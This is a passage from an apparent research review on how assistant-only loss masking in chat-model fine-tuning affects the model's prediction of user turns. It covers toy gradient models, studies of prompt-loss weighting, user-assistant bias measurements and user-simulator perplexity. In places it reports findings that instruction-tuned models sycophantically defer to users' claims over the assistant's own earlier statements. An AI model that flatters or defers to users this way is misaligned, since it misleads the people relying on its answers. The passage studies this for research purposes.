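The overlap between two gradients is the same in either order. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, includes a theorem that the influence of one example on another in a single step is symmetric. If training on replies can change how the model predicts user turns, training on user turns can change its replies. Removing the mask to protect user-turn prediction therefore also affects the Assistant. The two effects can differ in size. Ren found that the influence between pairs of digits was not strictly symmetric, and attributed the difference to the error and correction terms.

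### A toy model with a shared weight

A model with three weights is enough to show how this works. Suppose the model only has to decide whether to use a certain style token, such as a bullet point. In each role, the token's logit is the sum of a shared weight and a weight that applies to that role alone:

z_assistant = s + a

z_user = s + u

The token's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its logit. Before fine-tuning, s is −2 and the other two weights are 0, so the logit is −2 and the probability is 12% in both roles. The token appears 88% of the time in the training replies, so the assistant-only loss is lowest when the assistant's logit is +2.

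Raising s by one unit has the same effect on the assistant's logit as raising a by one unit, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount. It never changes u, because the loss includes no user tokens. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × (0.88 − 0.12) = 0.076 to both s and a, so the assistant's logit rises by 0.152 and the user's by 0.076. When the assistant's logit has risen four units to +2, s and a have each risen by 2. The user's logit has then risen from −2 to 0, and the probability of a bullet point in the user's turn has risen from 12% to 50%.

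The general formula gives the same answer. With the weights in the order s, a, u, the gradient of the assistant's logit is (1, 1, 0) and that of the user's logit is (1, 0, 1). The dot product of the two gradients is 1, and that of the assistant's gradient with itself is 2, so the user's logit moves half as far as the assistant's.

If the loss also includes the user's tokens, from realistic messages in which the token appears 12% of the time, training ends with the assistant's logit at +2 and the user's back at −2. When the two roles have equal weight in the loss, the user's probability first rises to about 25% before falling back, because the user loss starts at its minimum and corrects nothing until the shared weight has moved. An unmasked run that stops early can therefore still show some spillover.

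| Set-up | Token in assistant turns | Token in user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12% | 12% |
| Assistant-only loss, shared and role-specific weights | 88% | 50% |
| Assistant-only loss, shared weight only | 88% | 88% |
| Assistant-only loss, role-specific weights only | 88% | 12% |
| Loss on both roles, shared and role-specific weights | 88% | 12% |

The Assistant reaches 88% in every trained case, with or without the mask. In this model the mask affects only the user's turn, so it cannot be the reason the Assistant's own text is so consistent. Real networks have limited capacity and training time, so scoring user tokens might make the Assistant's text less consistent. That effect would come from competition for resources, which is not part of the argument from one-sided training.

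The table also shows that sharing more weights between the roles increases overgeneralization and reduces the difference between them. If every weight is shared, the Assistant's habit spreads completely to the user, and the model treats the two speakers the same. The habit doesn't spread if no weight is shared, and the speakers then differ as much as possible. The original argument's conclusion that training changes the Assistant but not the user requires the gradients for the two roles not to overlap.

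Sharing doesn't settle the direction of the effect either. A model might represent the role as a contrast, with a weight d that it adds in assistant turns and subtracts in user turns:

z_assistant = s + d

z_user = s − d

Training the Assistant now raises s and d equally. The two changes cancel in the user's turn, so the token's probability there stays at 12%. If the contrast has more weight, with √3 × d in place of d, the user's logit falls to −4 and the probability drops to 2%, which makes the predicted user less like the Assistant. This could happen for traits that already distinguish people who ask questions from people who answer them in the pre-training text.

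By the same arithmetic, training can also make the model worse at predicting user text without giving the predicted user any assistant-like trait. Suppose an abbreviation starts at 50% in both roles, and training on replies that avoid it lowers its logit in assistant turns to −4. In the original model with a shared weight, the user's logit falls to −2, so the predicted user writes the abbreviation 12% of the time, while real users still write it 50% of the time. Perplexity on real user text rises from 2.0 to 3.1 for this choice, compared with a rise from 1.4 to 2.0 in the bullet-point example. Because perplexity rises in both cases, it can't show whether the predicted user has picked up one of the Assistant's habits or lost one of its own.

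How much real networks share between roles has to be measured. Marks and colleagues report that chat models largely reuse their base models' features (internal patterns that stand for particular concepts). In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the chat model. This suggests that post-training works mainly through components that other characters also use, which makes spillover more likely. The count is only a rough guide, because a few new features could do a lot to keep the roles apart, and some of the chat-specific features researchers have found respond to the chat template's tokens.

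### The route through attention

The toy model ignores the order of the text. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all chat models, each token position has its own activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes there. Later positions read from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. The activations at a user position therefore both predict the next token and hold information that later positions can use.

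Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how the training gradient divides between these functions. Imagine that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the parameters. The gradient of the total loss is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j. The terms with j equal to i train a position to predict the token that follows it. The terms with j greater than i train it to help with later predictions.

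Assistant-only loss removes ℓⱼ wherever the next token belongs to the user. Activations inside the user's message then receive gradient only from the loss on the Assistant's reply, whereas a full-sequence loss would also train them to predict what the user will write next. Assistant-only loss could therefore produce the kind of dominance called resource monopolization, where the model processes the user's words mainly to answer them.

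The loss on the reply sends no gradient back through the top layer's output at a user position, because that output feeds only the prediction made at that position. The top layer's parameters still change, since the network applies the same parameters at assistant positions.

A gradient that favours preparation for the reply may have little effect if the model doesn't need to prepare. Wu and colleagues give two possible reasons why activations at one position help with predictions at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help later. To tell these apart, they compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones, which were trained so that the loss at one position sends no gradient back to earlier positions.

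Ordinary and myopic training gave very different results on an artificial task in which the correct output sometimes depended on a sum of sines of the ten previous inputs. The sum is much easier to produce if the network has computed each sine in advance. With ordinary training, a two-layer transformer reached errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum was needed. With myopic training, the errors were between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26. The ordinary network learned to pre-cache the sines even when only 1% of the outputs required the sum.

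On natural text, myopic training did only slightly worse than ordinary training. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.40 with myopic training and 3.28 with ordinary training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all reached only 5.33, so most of the benefit of context remained without pre-caching. The gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size in the Pythia family, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

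These experiments scored every token of ordinary text, in sequences of 64 tokens. In that setting, pre-caching can raise the loss, because computation devoted to later tokens can make the next prediction worse. Assistant-only loss ignores predictions inside the user's turn, so fine-tuning could produce more pre-caching there than pre-training did. But fine-tuning is short and starts from a model that already predicts text well. The features it already computes while processing a question may serve the reply well enough that little has to change.

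*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also provides direct evidence about planning in chat models, from the Qwen 3 family. Under its strict definition, a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to produce it later and to write a suitable lead-up. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Among the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when needed. Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely.

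The models seldom planned far ahead, though. When they completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but rarely shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. An answer may begin dozens of tokens after the start of a question, so these results give little reason to expect a model to plan its reply in detail while still processing the user's message. The results are compatible with a rougher kind of anticipation, such as an early estimate of the topic or of how risky the request is.

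Hanna and Ameisen also explain why predicting future text from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model plans. Researchers often make these predictions with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. If a model only ever counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but counting takes no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information that a probe can detect from sites where an intervention changes the output, and finds that whether such sites form depends on the model's size and architecture. Probe results are even harder to interpret on user turns, because a question normally reveals the topic of its answer, so a probe that detects this topic at a user position may have detected only what the user asked.

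G. and Lindsey intervened on user positions in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model open prompts such as "Think of a food", let it answer, and asked whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They then replaced the information stored at the user's tokens with information from another prompt, "Describe haggis". When the model had freely chosen another food, the swap could make it wrongly report that the opening was not its own. This happened for all eight topics with at least one timing of the swap. In the reverse test, the researchers planted an opening about haggis, which the model normally detected. After the swap, the probability that it reported the planted text fell below 1% for four of the five topics tested and to 16% for the other.

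G. and Lindsey read this as evidence that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens. The result shows that information at those tokens affects the model's judgement of its own reply. But the swapped-in information came from a prompt that mentions haggis, so it may represent the user's request rather than the model's intention. The experiment also doesn't connect this storage to the loss mask. Testing that connection would require comparing models trained on the same conversations with and without loss on the user's tokens.

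### Four hypotheses

Since the gradient analysis allows several outcomes, it helps to state them as hypotheses with different predictions.

Under separation, post-training leaves user-turn prediction more or less intact. The argument from one-sided training assumes separation, which requires the model to keep the roles apart well enough that updates on replies have little net effect on user turns. Marks and colleagues offer some indirect support, reporting that in their experience a chat model's continuations of text outside a chat transcript usually look very similar to a base model's. But spillover is more likely in user turns, because they share the chat template and are much closer to the training data than raw documents are.

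Spillover makes the predicted user more like the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a related possibility, "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in all of the model's text, or in all of the characters it plays. This process doesn't require the Assistant to have goals. In the toy model, bullet points spread because two logits depend on the same weight.

Under decay, user-turn prediction gets worse without becoming assistant-like. Ren notes that fine-tuning on narrow data can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new data doesn't exercise. Preference training could also cause decay. When DPO lowers the probability of a token in a rejected answer, the gradient raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. Ren and Sutherland call the resulting concentration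 of probability the "squeezing effect", and use it to explain why too much DPO can make even the preferred answers less likely. If the effect reaches user turns through shared parameters, the user turns the model predicts may become repetitive.

The fourth hypothesis is that the mask has no important effect. On this view, the model treats the Assistant differently for reasons that would still apply if every token counted in the loss.

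The content of the data is one of several possible reasons a model might privilege the Assistant even without training only on the Assistant's tokens. Assistant replies in a chat dataset tend to follow one set of rules about tone, format and self-description, while user messages come from many people with different habits. Because the Assistant's text is more consistent, a model trained equally on both sides would still learn a clearer picture of the Assistant and predict its turns more confidently.

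Another possible cause, which G. and Lindsey suggest, is the selection of replies for task success or human approval. Developers usually don't select user messages this way. Selection and training only on assistant turns normally occur together, so they are hard to separate in a finished model, and in reinforcement learning they are almost inseparable.

Safety training is another possible explanation. It could keep the Assistant in character and also teach the model to avoid dangerous content no matter who is speaking. The second effect would look as if the Assistant's values had spread to other speakers.

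The last candidate is pre-training. Marks and colleagues suggest that text about each generation of assistants adds to the concept of an AI assistant that later models learn in pre-training. Part of the Assistant's special standing could then already be present in the base model, so comparing a chat model with its base would miss it.

| Hypothesis | Perplexity on real user text | Generated user turns | Effect of adding loss on user tokens | Effect of later training stages |
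|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Close to the base model's | Like a person writing to a chatbot | Small improvement as the model fits the new data | Little change |
| Spillover | Usually higher | Fluent, but with the Assistant's style or views | The Assistant's traits recede from user turns | Traits spread further as the Assistant changes |
| Decay | Higher | Generic, repetitive or broken | Quality recovers | Quality falls with more training |
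| No mask effect | No fixed prediction | Much the same with or without the mask | The Assistant keeps its special treatment | Changes follow the data and selection methods |

Perplexity on user turns is hard to interpret. Spillover can lower it, because users and assistants discuss the same subjects, so a model fine-tuned on medical replies may get better at predicting patients' questions. A chat model may also predict user turns better than its base model simply because it has learned the chat template. If perplexity rises, researchers still have to read the user turns the model generates to tell spillover from decay.

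Adding loss on user tokens will normally improve user-turn prediction whichever hypothesis is true, because it trains that prediction directly. An improvement is therefore weak evidence that the mask caused any earlier damage. A more informative test is whether the Assistant's stability, confidence or influence on other text declines when the mask is removed. The user messages also have to be realistic. If half the messages in a synthetic dataset contained bullet points, training on them would bring the toy model's probability of bullet points in the user's turn to 50%, the same level that spillover produced.

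If the Assistant's special treatment grows sharply between two of the usual post-training stages, the mask can't be the whole explanation, because all of these stages exclude the user's tokens from the loss. Selection or data content would be more plausible causes, although each stage also adds updates, which could increase spillover or decay on their own.

The hypotheses can all be true at once. A model might give its predicted user the Assistant's neat formatting and lose the ability to imitate typing errors, while safety training alone makes its Assistant stable. Reversing the mask, so that a model trains only on the user's tokens in the same conversations, would help separate the causes. If training on only one speaker's tokens is enough to create privilege, this model should privilege the user. If privilege comes from consistent and carefully selected text, its predicted user should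 remain as varied as the people who wrote the messages.

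## Experiments that vary the training objective

Researchers have varied the loss on user tokens in hundreds of training runs, nearly always to find out which setting produces the most capable assistant. They score the resulting models on benchmark questions, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about whether the models privilege the assistant persona. A few measurements are more direct, including one of how assistant-only loss changes the probability the model assigns to the user's words.

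### Prompt loss and benchmark scores

Most of this work uses single exchanges. The prompt is the user's request, with any material the user supplies, and the response is the assistant's reply. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the two parts separate weights:

L = −(1/N) × [λₚ × Σ log p(prompt token) + λᵣ × Σ log p(response token)]

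Here N is the number of tokens whose weight isn't zero. Assistant-only loss sets λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1, and full-sequence loss sets both to 1. Values of λₚ between 0 and 1 give the user's text partial weight. Any nonzero prompt weight also lowers each reply token's weight in the average, because N then includes the prompt tokens.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to offer a prompt weight, set to 0.01 by default, which was meant to stabilise training when responses were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested this with ten weights from 0 to 1, two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and three versions of the Alpaca dataset, using one random seed. Across thirteen benchmarks, the weight had a statistically significant effect only for the version with short responses, where the fitted curve peaked at a weight of about 0.24. The best weight also depended on the task.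 Scores on two tests of long-form writing rose by around twenty percentage points as the weight approached 1, while the weight made a difference of less than two points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko built the short-response dataset by reversing long-response examples, so the model reads an answer and has to write the question that produced it. In these examples, the scored response is a user's request and the prompt contains an assistant's answer. Raising the prompt weight therefore trained the model more on assistant text, which may be why its long-form writing improved so much.

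Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets and tested it on 21 benchmarks. Adding the user's text to the loss at full weight raised the average score on 18 conventional language tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points for every dataset. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares replies with those of an older model, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% for one dataset but hardly changed for LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples. In general, the method helped most when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples.

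Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. After training on LIMA, the model with prompt loss predicted the training responses slightly worse than the masked model did (a response-token loss of 1.45 against 1.37), but it predicted responses from another dataset better (1.17 against 1.32). Training on the user's words improved the model's predictions of the Assistant's words in unseen conversations, as one would expect if the two roles share parameters.

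Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They fine-tuned five base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets using 35 combinations of prompt and response loss weights, for a total of 525 runs. They evaluated the models on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation. Assistant-only loss gave the best average score for none of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset, and full-sequence loss for only one. The best results usually came from a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate-to-high weight on the response. On average, the best combination beat assistant-only loss by 6.55%. The gain ranged from 0.45% for the smallest Llama model on LIMA to 20.25% for Mistral 7B on a cleaned version of Alpaca, where the best weights were 0.6 for the prompt and 0.4 for the response. Models trained with the best weights also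 kept an advantage after further training with DPO.

A developer should expect less than the average gain, because that average compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, chosen using the same benchmark scores, and there were only enough runs for one per combination. Random variation alone would usually make some other setting look better than the standard one. When Chatterjee and colleagues looked at the benchmarks separately, the best prompt weight was still zero in 32 of 75 cases.

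The three studies also disagree about when prompt loss helps. Both 2024 papers found the clearest benefit when responses were short compared with prompts, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues found that higher prompt weights tended to do best on datasets with relatively long responses. Their evidence is very weak, because it is a rank correlation of 0.5 across three datasets, the smallest positive value possible with three untied points.

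*Post-Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of a loss mask more cleanly, though the mask covers part of the response itself. The model gives an answer first and then justifies it. Two training runs used the same data, settings and random seeds, but one computed the loss on the whole response and the other only on the justification. Excluding the answer from the loss raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 points in all nine pairings of three models and three tests. A model can therefore do better on part of its text when the loss excludes that part.

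None of these benchmarks measures the Assistant persona. A model can answer more questions correctly without its Assistant becoming more stable, more confident or more influential over other speakers' text. Models trained on both speakers' words often matched or beat those trained only on the assistant's, so a model can learn to be a competent assistant without masking the user's words in training.

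### How the probability of the user's words changed

Chatterjee and colleagues also made a measurement directly relevant to the argument from one-sided training. They computed the average log-probability per token of prompts and responses from Tülu 2, one of their three training datasets, under three base models (Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) and their fine-tuned versions. After training with loss on the response only, the prompts were less likely than under the base model in all three cases, even though they came from the training data and the models had read them as context. The probability of the responses hardly changed, except in Mistral.

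The prompts became more likely in Gemma and Llama with each model's best combination of weights. Mistral's best combination gave the prompt no weight, and its prompt probabilities showed little increase.

At least for these models and this data, training with no loss on user tokens still changed how the models predicted those tokens. This is also evidence against the separation hypothesis. But an average log-probability, like perplexity, doesn't show whether the change is spillover or decay. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that the change harms the model's understanding of instructions, but they didn't examine what kind of user text the models now preferred.

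Some of the 525 runs reversed the usual mask and computed the loss only on the prompt. With Tülu 2, this training improved on the base model on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the two smaller datasets, the improvement appeared mainly on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow instructions that a program can verify. Learning to predict requests thus made the models better at carrying them out. Part of this improvement may come from familiarity with the format, but the improvement is hard to explain if the user and assistant roles rely on separate parameters.

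*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the user turns written by Qwen3.5-2B, although neither explicitly trained those turns.

### A mask comparison with film characters

The closest published test of the loss mask's effect on a persona uses characters from films. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on film dialogues together with short biographies of both speakers. They trained one version with loss only on the final turn of a target character, and the other with loss on every token, including the biographies. The models then wrote new conversations, and a separately trained judge model guessed from these which of three candidate biographies was the target's.

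When given only the target's turns, the judge chose correctly for 67.2% of the masked model's conversations and 71.2% of the unmasked model's, compared with 33.3% by chance. When also given the other speaker's turns, it scored 78.2% for each model. Restricting the loss to one character's words therefore didn't make that character more recognisable, and in some conditions made it slightly less so.

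Occhipinti and colleagues also counted conversations in which a rare word from the target's biography appeared in the other speaker's turns. This happened in 83 of the masked model's 4,375 conversations (1.90%) and 115 of the unmasked model's (2.63%). If training on a single speaker made a model give that speaker's traits to other speakers, the masked model should have had more of these conversations.

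The comparison is weak evidence about dominance, though. The prompt for the other speaker included the target's biography, so the model could copy words from it. The model trained without the mask had also learned to predict biographies, which is another possible reason for it to reproduce them. The experiment also used only one random seed and started from a model that already had an Assistant persona. It shows that researchers can measure a persona while changing the mask, but it doesn't settle whether masking makes a model privilege the Assistant.

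### Whose statements the model relies on

Training can also make a model treat the two roles differently as sources of information. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with conversations in which the user and the assistant contradict each other. The user might say that a chair is green, the assistant that it is yellow, and the user then asks what colour it is. The test has 1,042 conversations about colours and 1,946 in which the speakers assign different numbers to the same letter. Each speaker's claim comes last equally often, so a model that always repeats the latest claim shows no overall preference for either speaker.

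The score is

(N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

where N_user counts answers that match the user's claim and N_assistant counts those that match the assistant's. It runs from −1, when the model always follows the assistant, to 1, when it always follows the user. Answers that match neither claim don't count. On the number questions, GPT-4o gave the user's value 72.9% of the time and the assistant's 12.8%, for a score of 0.70. Averaged with the colour questions, its score was 0.78, the highest of the 52 models tested.

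Pan and colleagues conclude that base models are close to neutral, most instruction-tuned models strongly favour the user's information, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are again close to neutral. Their published answer rates give these averages for three sizes of open model:

| Model family and size | Base | Instruction-tuned | Distilled reasoning model |
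|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.02 | +0.74 | +0.17 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.18 | +0.57 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 32B | +0.28 | +0.41 | +0.24 |

The pattern is clear for the two smaller models and much weaker for the largest. It is also unsurprising that a base model is neutral, because it has had little or no training on what the role markers mean. Pan and colleagues tested the study's commercial models between April and August 2025. Several from the Claude 3 and GPT-4 generations had a strong user bias, while the newer Claude 4 and GPT-5 models showed little or none by the study's measure.

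The bias also appears in claims less artificial than those about letters and chairs. Pan and colleagues rewrote the number questions as everyday claims, for example about how many paperclips are in a jar. Models that favoured the user in the original test generally did so here too, and their scores on the everyday claims correlated with their scores on the two original sets at 0.71 and 0.81.

To find out why reasoning models are more neutral, Pan and colleagues read 100 reasoning traces each from QwQ-32B and a distilled Llama model. In 88 of the QwQ traces and 65 of the Llama traces, the model looked for the most recent value, regardless of who had stated it. In some of these, it first searched for a hidden pattern in the numbers. The models rarely decided explicitly to trust one speaker, and when they did, their choices were fairly evenly divided. A model can therefore score near zero by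 following a recency rule, without having judged the two speakers equally reliable.

Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on several kinds of data. DPO on two common datasets of human and AI preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, increased the user bias in both models. Supervised fine-tuning on three datasets of worked reasoning reduced it. A dataset designed to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinions, had only a small effect. Because the preference runs used DPO and the reasoning runs used supervised fine-tuning, the results show the effects of typical combinations of method and data, but not how much each contributed.

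In another set of runs, Pan and colleagues kept the method fixed, using DPO on the contradictory conversations themselves. To create a bias toward the assistant, they marked the answer with the assistant's claim as chosen and the one with the user's claim as rejected. They swapped these labels to create a bias toward the user. A few hundred training steps were enough to move the models in either direction. Training on colours also changed answers about numbers, and vice versa. The shift carried over to two sets of longer debates, one on philosophical questions and one on policy, while scores in mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge hardly changed.

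These runs are useful for judging the loss mask because DPO scores only the Assistant's answers, not the prompt. Training in both directions used the same conversations, but the models ended up with opposite biases because the choice of preferred answer decided which speaker they relied on. Pan and colleagues mention loss masks as one of the differences between roles that could create a bias, but they didn't vary the mask.

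User bias also differs from persona privilege. The test measures whose statements the model relies on when it writes an assistant reply, whereas persona privilege concerns how the model treats the characters whose text it produces. A model can always defer to the user and still have a very stable Assistant, since deference may be one of the Assistant's traits. Assistant-only loss makes such deference easy to learn, because the scored replies answer the user's requests and human raters may prefer replies that accept what the user has said. A strong user bias therefore doesn't count against the claim that training favours the Assistant, nor does a reasoning model's neutrality support it.

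### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have changed only the loss mask and then measured how the model treats the Assistant compared with the user. The experiment would start with a single base model and a single dataset of real conversations. A fully open model such as Olmo would suit it, because researchers could check how much chat text the base model had already learned to predict. They would then fine-tune at least four copies:

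| Copy | Text that counts in the loss | What the copy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant-only | The assistant's replies | The usual practice |
| All tokens | Both speakers' text | Whether scoring the user's words removes the Assistant's special treatment |
| User-only | The user's messages | Whether special treatment goes to whichever speaker the loss covers |
| Swapped labels | The same replies, now under the user's marker | Whether special treatment depends on the role marker or on the text |

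The user-only copy has precedents in Chatterjee and colleagues' prompt-only runs and in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which describes models trained to write user turns. The less familiar swapped copy is trained to write the helpful replies under the user's marker, with the user's messages placed under the assistant's marker. The scored words are the same as in the assistant-only copy. If the model becomes most confident and consistent when writing helpful replies under the user's marker, the content of those replies is enough to explain the effect. If the model still treats text under the assistant's marker differently, the likely source is the base model's existing associations with that marker.

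Each copy should train on the same number of scored tokens. Suppose the dataset has 100 million assistant tokens and 40 million user tokens. The user-only copy can be scored on at most 40 million tokens in one pass, so the other copies should each be scored on 40 million chosen at random, with the full conversations still included as context. In the all-tokens copy, about 28.6 million of these would be assistant tokens and 11.4 million user tokens. That copy would therefore be trained on fewer assistant tokens than the assistant-only copy, which could weaken the Assistant for reasons unrelated to the user's words. A fifth copy, scored on 28.6 million assistant tokens and no others, would control for this.

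The experiments have to test each copy on text from both speakers. One measure is the copy's perplexity on messages from people whose conversations were not in the training data, compared with the base model's. Researchers would also have each copy write user turns and ask judges, who don't know which copy wrote which turn, whether a person might have sent them. To tell spillover from decay, the judges should record assistant-like habits separately from repetition and incoherence. The four earlier hypotheses predict different combinations of these results.

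Preference tests would show whether the Assistant's wishes affect the user's text. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) already provides such a test, in which the model predicts a user's coin toss that decides between a harmless and a harmful task. Researchers should also ask each copy's Assistant directly which task it would prefer, because the different losses may change the preference itself. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from story characters who resemble them, so text outside the assistant's turns can change the Assistant too.

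An effect on preferences may not appear after supervised fine-tuning alone. Nguyen found that the coin-toss bias in OLMo 3.1 Instruct did not change during supervised fine-tuning and appeared only with DPO on chat preferences. A parallel version of the model, whose DPO data compared reasoning, didn't acquire the bias. Since DPO computes no loss on the prompt in either case, this suggests that the content of the preference data matters. If researchers tested the copies only after supervised fine-tuning, they might find no bias in any of them and learn little about the mask. They should therefore put every copy through the same DPO stage on chat preferences and test it before and after. In another version of the experiment, they could add an ordinary prediction loss on user messages during DPO and see whether the bias still appears.

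Each copy would need to be trained with several random seeds, because the differences between masked and unmasked training in the film-character study were often only a few percentage points or less. The experiment need not take many resources. Chatterjee and colleagues trained all their models on eight graphics processors and released the code, and their experiments already include assistant-only, full-sequence and prompt-only training of the same base models on the same data. Retraining a few of those models and giving them the persona tests would give a first answer, even without the matched token counts and swapped labels.

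## How well chat models predict the user's turn

Existing chat models provide a partial test of whether assistant-only loss leaves unchanged how a model predicts the user. If it does, a chat model should predict real people's messages about as well as its base model, and the user turns it writes should read like a person's. Researchers have checked both, and the results often conflict. Some chat models assign real user messages a higher probability than their base models do, but when they write a user's reply themselves, they mostly repeat an earlier message or continue in the Assistant's voice.

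### Perplexity on real user messages

*Flipping the Dialogue* gives the most detailed perplexity figures. The researchers built UserLM, a pair of models that write the user's side of a conversation. They trained the base versions of two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. They measured perplexity on the user's words in 17,943 WildChat conversations from people not in the training data, and in 8,011 conversations from another dataset, PRISM.

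Each model was tested with and without an "intent", a short summary of what the user wanted, such as recommendations for places to see in Algeria. GPT-4o generated these summaries from the conversations.

| Model | WildChat, no intent | PRISM, no intent | WildChat, with intent | PRISM, with intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b-Base | 37.68 | 84.00 | 29.09 | 53.54 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 26.08 | 35.02 | 16.08 | 20.80 |
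| UserLM-1b | 8.30 | 18.58 | 7.78 | 10.33 |
| Llama3-8b-Base | 98.29 | 89.98 | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 26.19 | 40.25 | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| USP-8b | 32.08 | 50.91 | 21.78 | 30.16 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.60 | 14.92 | 4.33 | 7.42 |

The Instruct models are Meta's chat versions. Other researchers trained USP-8b, another user simulator, from the same 8-billion-parameter base model on 94,874 conversations from a different collection.

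A perplexity of 26.19 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 26 equally likely tokens. Converted to average loss per token, the WildChat scores without an intent are 4.59 for Llama3-8b-Base, 3.27 for the Instruct version and 1.72 for UserLM-8b. Post-training for the assistant role therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the base model and a model trained on user text, whereas decay in the ability to predict user turns would have widened it.

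The base models' scores probably understate how well they can predict users. Larger models normally predict text better, but on WildChat without an intent, the 8-billion-parameter base model did far worse than the 1-billion one. This is probably because base models have little or no experience with chat templates, so at the start of a user's turn they may predict an article, a list or a piece of code. The Instruct model has learned that a request comes next.

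A few badly predicted tokens can raise perplexity a lot. Suppose a model predicts 19 of a message's 20 tokens with a perplexity of 20, but gives the first token a probability of one in a million because it was predicting a different kind of document. Its perplexity on the whole message is then 34. Including the intent should reduce this problem, since it describes the sort of text that follows. With an intent, the 8-billion-parameter base model nearly caught up with its Instruct version on PRISM (40.86 against 36.29).

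The Instruct models had other advantages. Their post-training data contained many conversations, so they had learned what people discuss with chatbots, even if the loss covered only the replies. The researchers also tried several prompts that told these models to act as users, and kept the one that gave the lowest perplexity on a validation set from WildChat.

The comparison gives the opposite result with a plainer format. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with their post-trained versions. The base models read the conversation as ordinary text, while the post-trained models also received an instruction to continue it as the user. The test conversations came from five collections, including WildChat.

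The base models had about the same perplexity on human messages as on their own output. The post-trained models had very low perplexity on their own output and much higher perplexity on human messages. Similar perplexity on both doesn't prove that a model predicts users accurately, because a model could have equally high perplexity on human text and on its own nonsense. Kang and colleagues therefore also compared the models' output with the human messages using MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 when two collections of text cover the same range. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the three collections with reported scores, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower.

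In Chatterjee and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, training on responses alone also lowered the probability that all three measured models assigned to the user's prompts. The direction of the effect varies with the format, the data and the training recipe. The perplexity results give little support to the idea that post-training leaves user-turn prediction unchanged, but they don't show a general improvement or decline.

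### Assistants that play the user

The Instruct models had lower perplexity but still did not imitate users convincingly. In one test in *Flipping the Dialogue*, a user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The model under test then writes the user's next message. If it offers an answer, it has stopped acting like the user, who wanted to know the answer.

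UserLM-8b stayed in the role in 93.95% of 2,000 such conversations. Llama3-8b-Instruct did so in 63.25%, GPT-4o-mini in 80.20% and GPT-4o in 38.85%. The study has no human score for comparison, and some real people would probably guess, so the large differences between models are more informative than the exact failure rates.

The assistant models differed from real users even more clearly in style. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, rated real users' opening messages as 90.15% likely to be human on average. The average was 80.21% for UserLM-8b's messages, 0.20% for Llama3-8b-Instruct's and 3.31% for GPT-4o's. The assistant models scored this low even though their prompt included the information that users make typos, use imperfect punctuation and tend to be lazy.

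A model's perplexity on real user messages can be a poor guide to how well it writes such messages. Without an intent, USP-8b had worse perplexity on WildChat than Llama3-8b-Instruct, yet its messages scored 77.73% on the Pangram test and it kept to the user's role 98.05% of the time. When researchers measure perplexity, the model predicts each token from the real person's earlier words, so an early misspelling or abrupt tone can guide its later predictions. When it writes the message itself, it has only its own earlier words to follow, so a tidy opening leads to more tidy text.

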